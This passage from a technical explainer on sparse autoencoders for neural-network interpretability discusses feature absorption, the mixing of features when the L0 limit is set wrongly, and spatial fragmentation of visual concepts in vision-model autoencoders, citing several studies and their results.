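In the toy experiment, absorption disappeared when the autoencoder was tied, meaning it used the same direction to detect and rebuild each feature. The parent's encoder row is then $p$, which gives a reading of 1 on both $p$ and $p + c$, so its atom must activate on both. When the features overlapped, the tied autoencoder still found their directions but no longer reconstructed the inputs perfectly.

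### A count that is too low or too high

A method that controls the count directly still has to be set to the right number. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generated vectors from 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions. The features were correlated, and 11 were active on average. A BatchTopK autoencoder limited to an average of 11 active atoms learned the features exactly. With a limit of 18, it learned many correct atoms and some that mixed features together. With a limit of 5, mixing affected every atom.

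The mixtures learned at a limit of 5 reconstructed the data better than the true dictionary, so they were not a failure of optimisation. The trained autoencoder had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an autoencoder with the true dictionary and the same limit. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when the limit is below the true count, the true dictionary is not even a local minimum of the reconstruction error. In a smaller experiment with five features, they started training at the true dictionary and set the limit to 1.8 instead of the correct 2. The atoms of four features each gained a component of the fifth, with the same sign as their correlation with it.

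A simplified case shows why the sign follows the correlation. Let feature 0 be present at strength 1 on 40% of inputs, and suppose the limit keeps its atom inactive. The decoder offset can supply a constant 0.4, leaving an average squared error of 0.24. Feature 1 is also present on 40% of inputs, and it does have an active atom. If feature 0 is present on 60% of those inputs and 27% of the others, the error is lowest, at 0.21, when feature 1's atom also supplies 0.33 of feature 0. If the shares are instead 20% and 53%, the best amount is −0.33.

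Sparsity methods are usually compared by their reconstruction error at equal L0. If the chosen L0 is too low, a correct dictionary has higher error than one that mixes features, which weakens this comparison as evidence for one method over another. The comparisons by Gao and colleagues and by Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore show more efficient reconstruction, but not necessarily more accurate features. L1 autoencoders have the same problem, since their penalty coefficient also determines an average L0.

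Nobody knows the true count for a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose estimating it from the average absolute cosine between atoms, because atoms that contain parts of the same features become more similar. In the toy model, this average was lowest at the correct L0. In autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and the atoms were most useful for classifying text at around the same L0. Many published autoencoders have an L0 below 100, which suggests their limits are too low. But some of the curves are nearly flat over a wide range, so the method is better at ruling out low values than at finding an exact one.

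The result also depends on whether L0 is lowered or raised to its final value. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started the 50-feature model at an L0 of 20 and gradually reduced it to 11, the autoencoder still found the true features, but when they started at 2 and increased it to 11, many atoms remained wrong. JumpReLU needed less precise tuning than a fixed limit, because a wide range of penalty coefficients led to an L0 close to the correct one.

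Mixing can lower the cost of a code at any budget if features often occur together. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, analyse perpendicular features that are either absent or present at strength 1. If each atom represents a single feature, every activation removes exactly 1 from the squared error, so

$$\text{average squared error} + \text{average L0} = \text{average number of features present}.$$

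The mixture $m$ can do better, because one activation on $p + c$ removes 2 from the error. Mencattini and colleagues show that when the best autoencoder at a given L0 mixes features, one that keeps them separate needs more active atoms to reconstruct equally well. The number of extra atoms depends on how often features occur together, though the exact equation relies on their simplified features. Because they measure sparsity by counting active atoms, the advantage of mixing does not come from L1.

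Gao and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with unlimited atoms and $k = 1$ could reconstruct everything perfectly by having an atom in every direction, but would explain nothing. L1 has the same solution, because a single atom along $x$ gives the lowest L1 norm of any perfect reconstruction. Neither measure penalizes the number of atoms in the dictionary.

### Visual concepts in pieces

Vision models such as DINOv2 divide an image into small patches and produce an activation vector for each. An atom for grass should fire across a whole lawn, but its activation map often has holes, with different atoms active on neighbouring patches of the same grass. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) reports this for ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU autoencoders.

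They attribute much of it to the loss treating every patch separately. Shuffling an image's patches, along with their codes, changes neither the reconstruction error nor the sparsity penalty. A code that uses one atom for the whole lawn therefore has no advantage over one that switches between atoms, if the loss on each patch is the same. This holds whether the penalty is L1 or the count.

The spatial version splits each patch's code into a smooth part and a local part, which represents edges and small objects. It adds a penalty when the smooth parts of neighbouring patches differ. In 300 comparisons per design on artificial images with known features, the spatial version had the higher MCC in the following shares.

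| Design | Higher MCC | Better reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 85.7% | 0% |
| TopK | 100% | 0% |
| BatchTopK | 100% | 0% |
| JumpReLU | 98.7% | 100% |

On real images, the TopK version's best atoms for labelled objects and surfaces reached 65.4% of a supervised classifier's F1 score, compared with 57.5% for ordinary TopK. The other three designs also improved. Part of the gain could come from the new encoder, which uses neighbouring patches as well as the current one. On the artificial images, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues therefore compared the same two-part autoencoder with and without the spatial penalty. At a well-chosen strength, the penalty alone raised the F1 score for detecting the true features by up to 6.9 percentage points.
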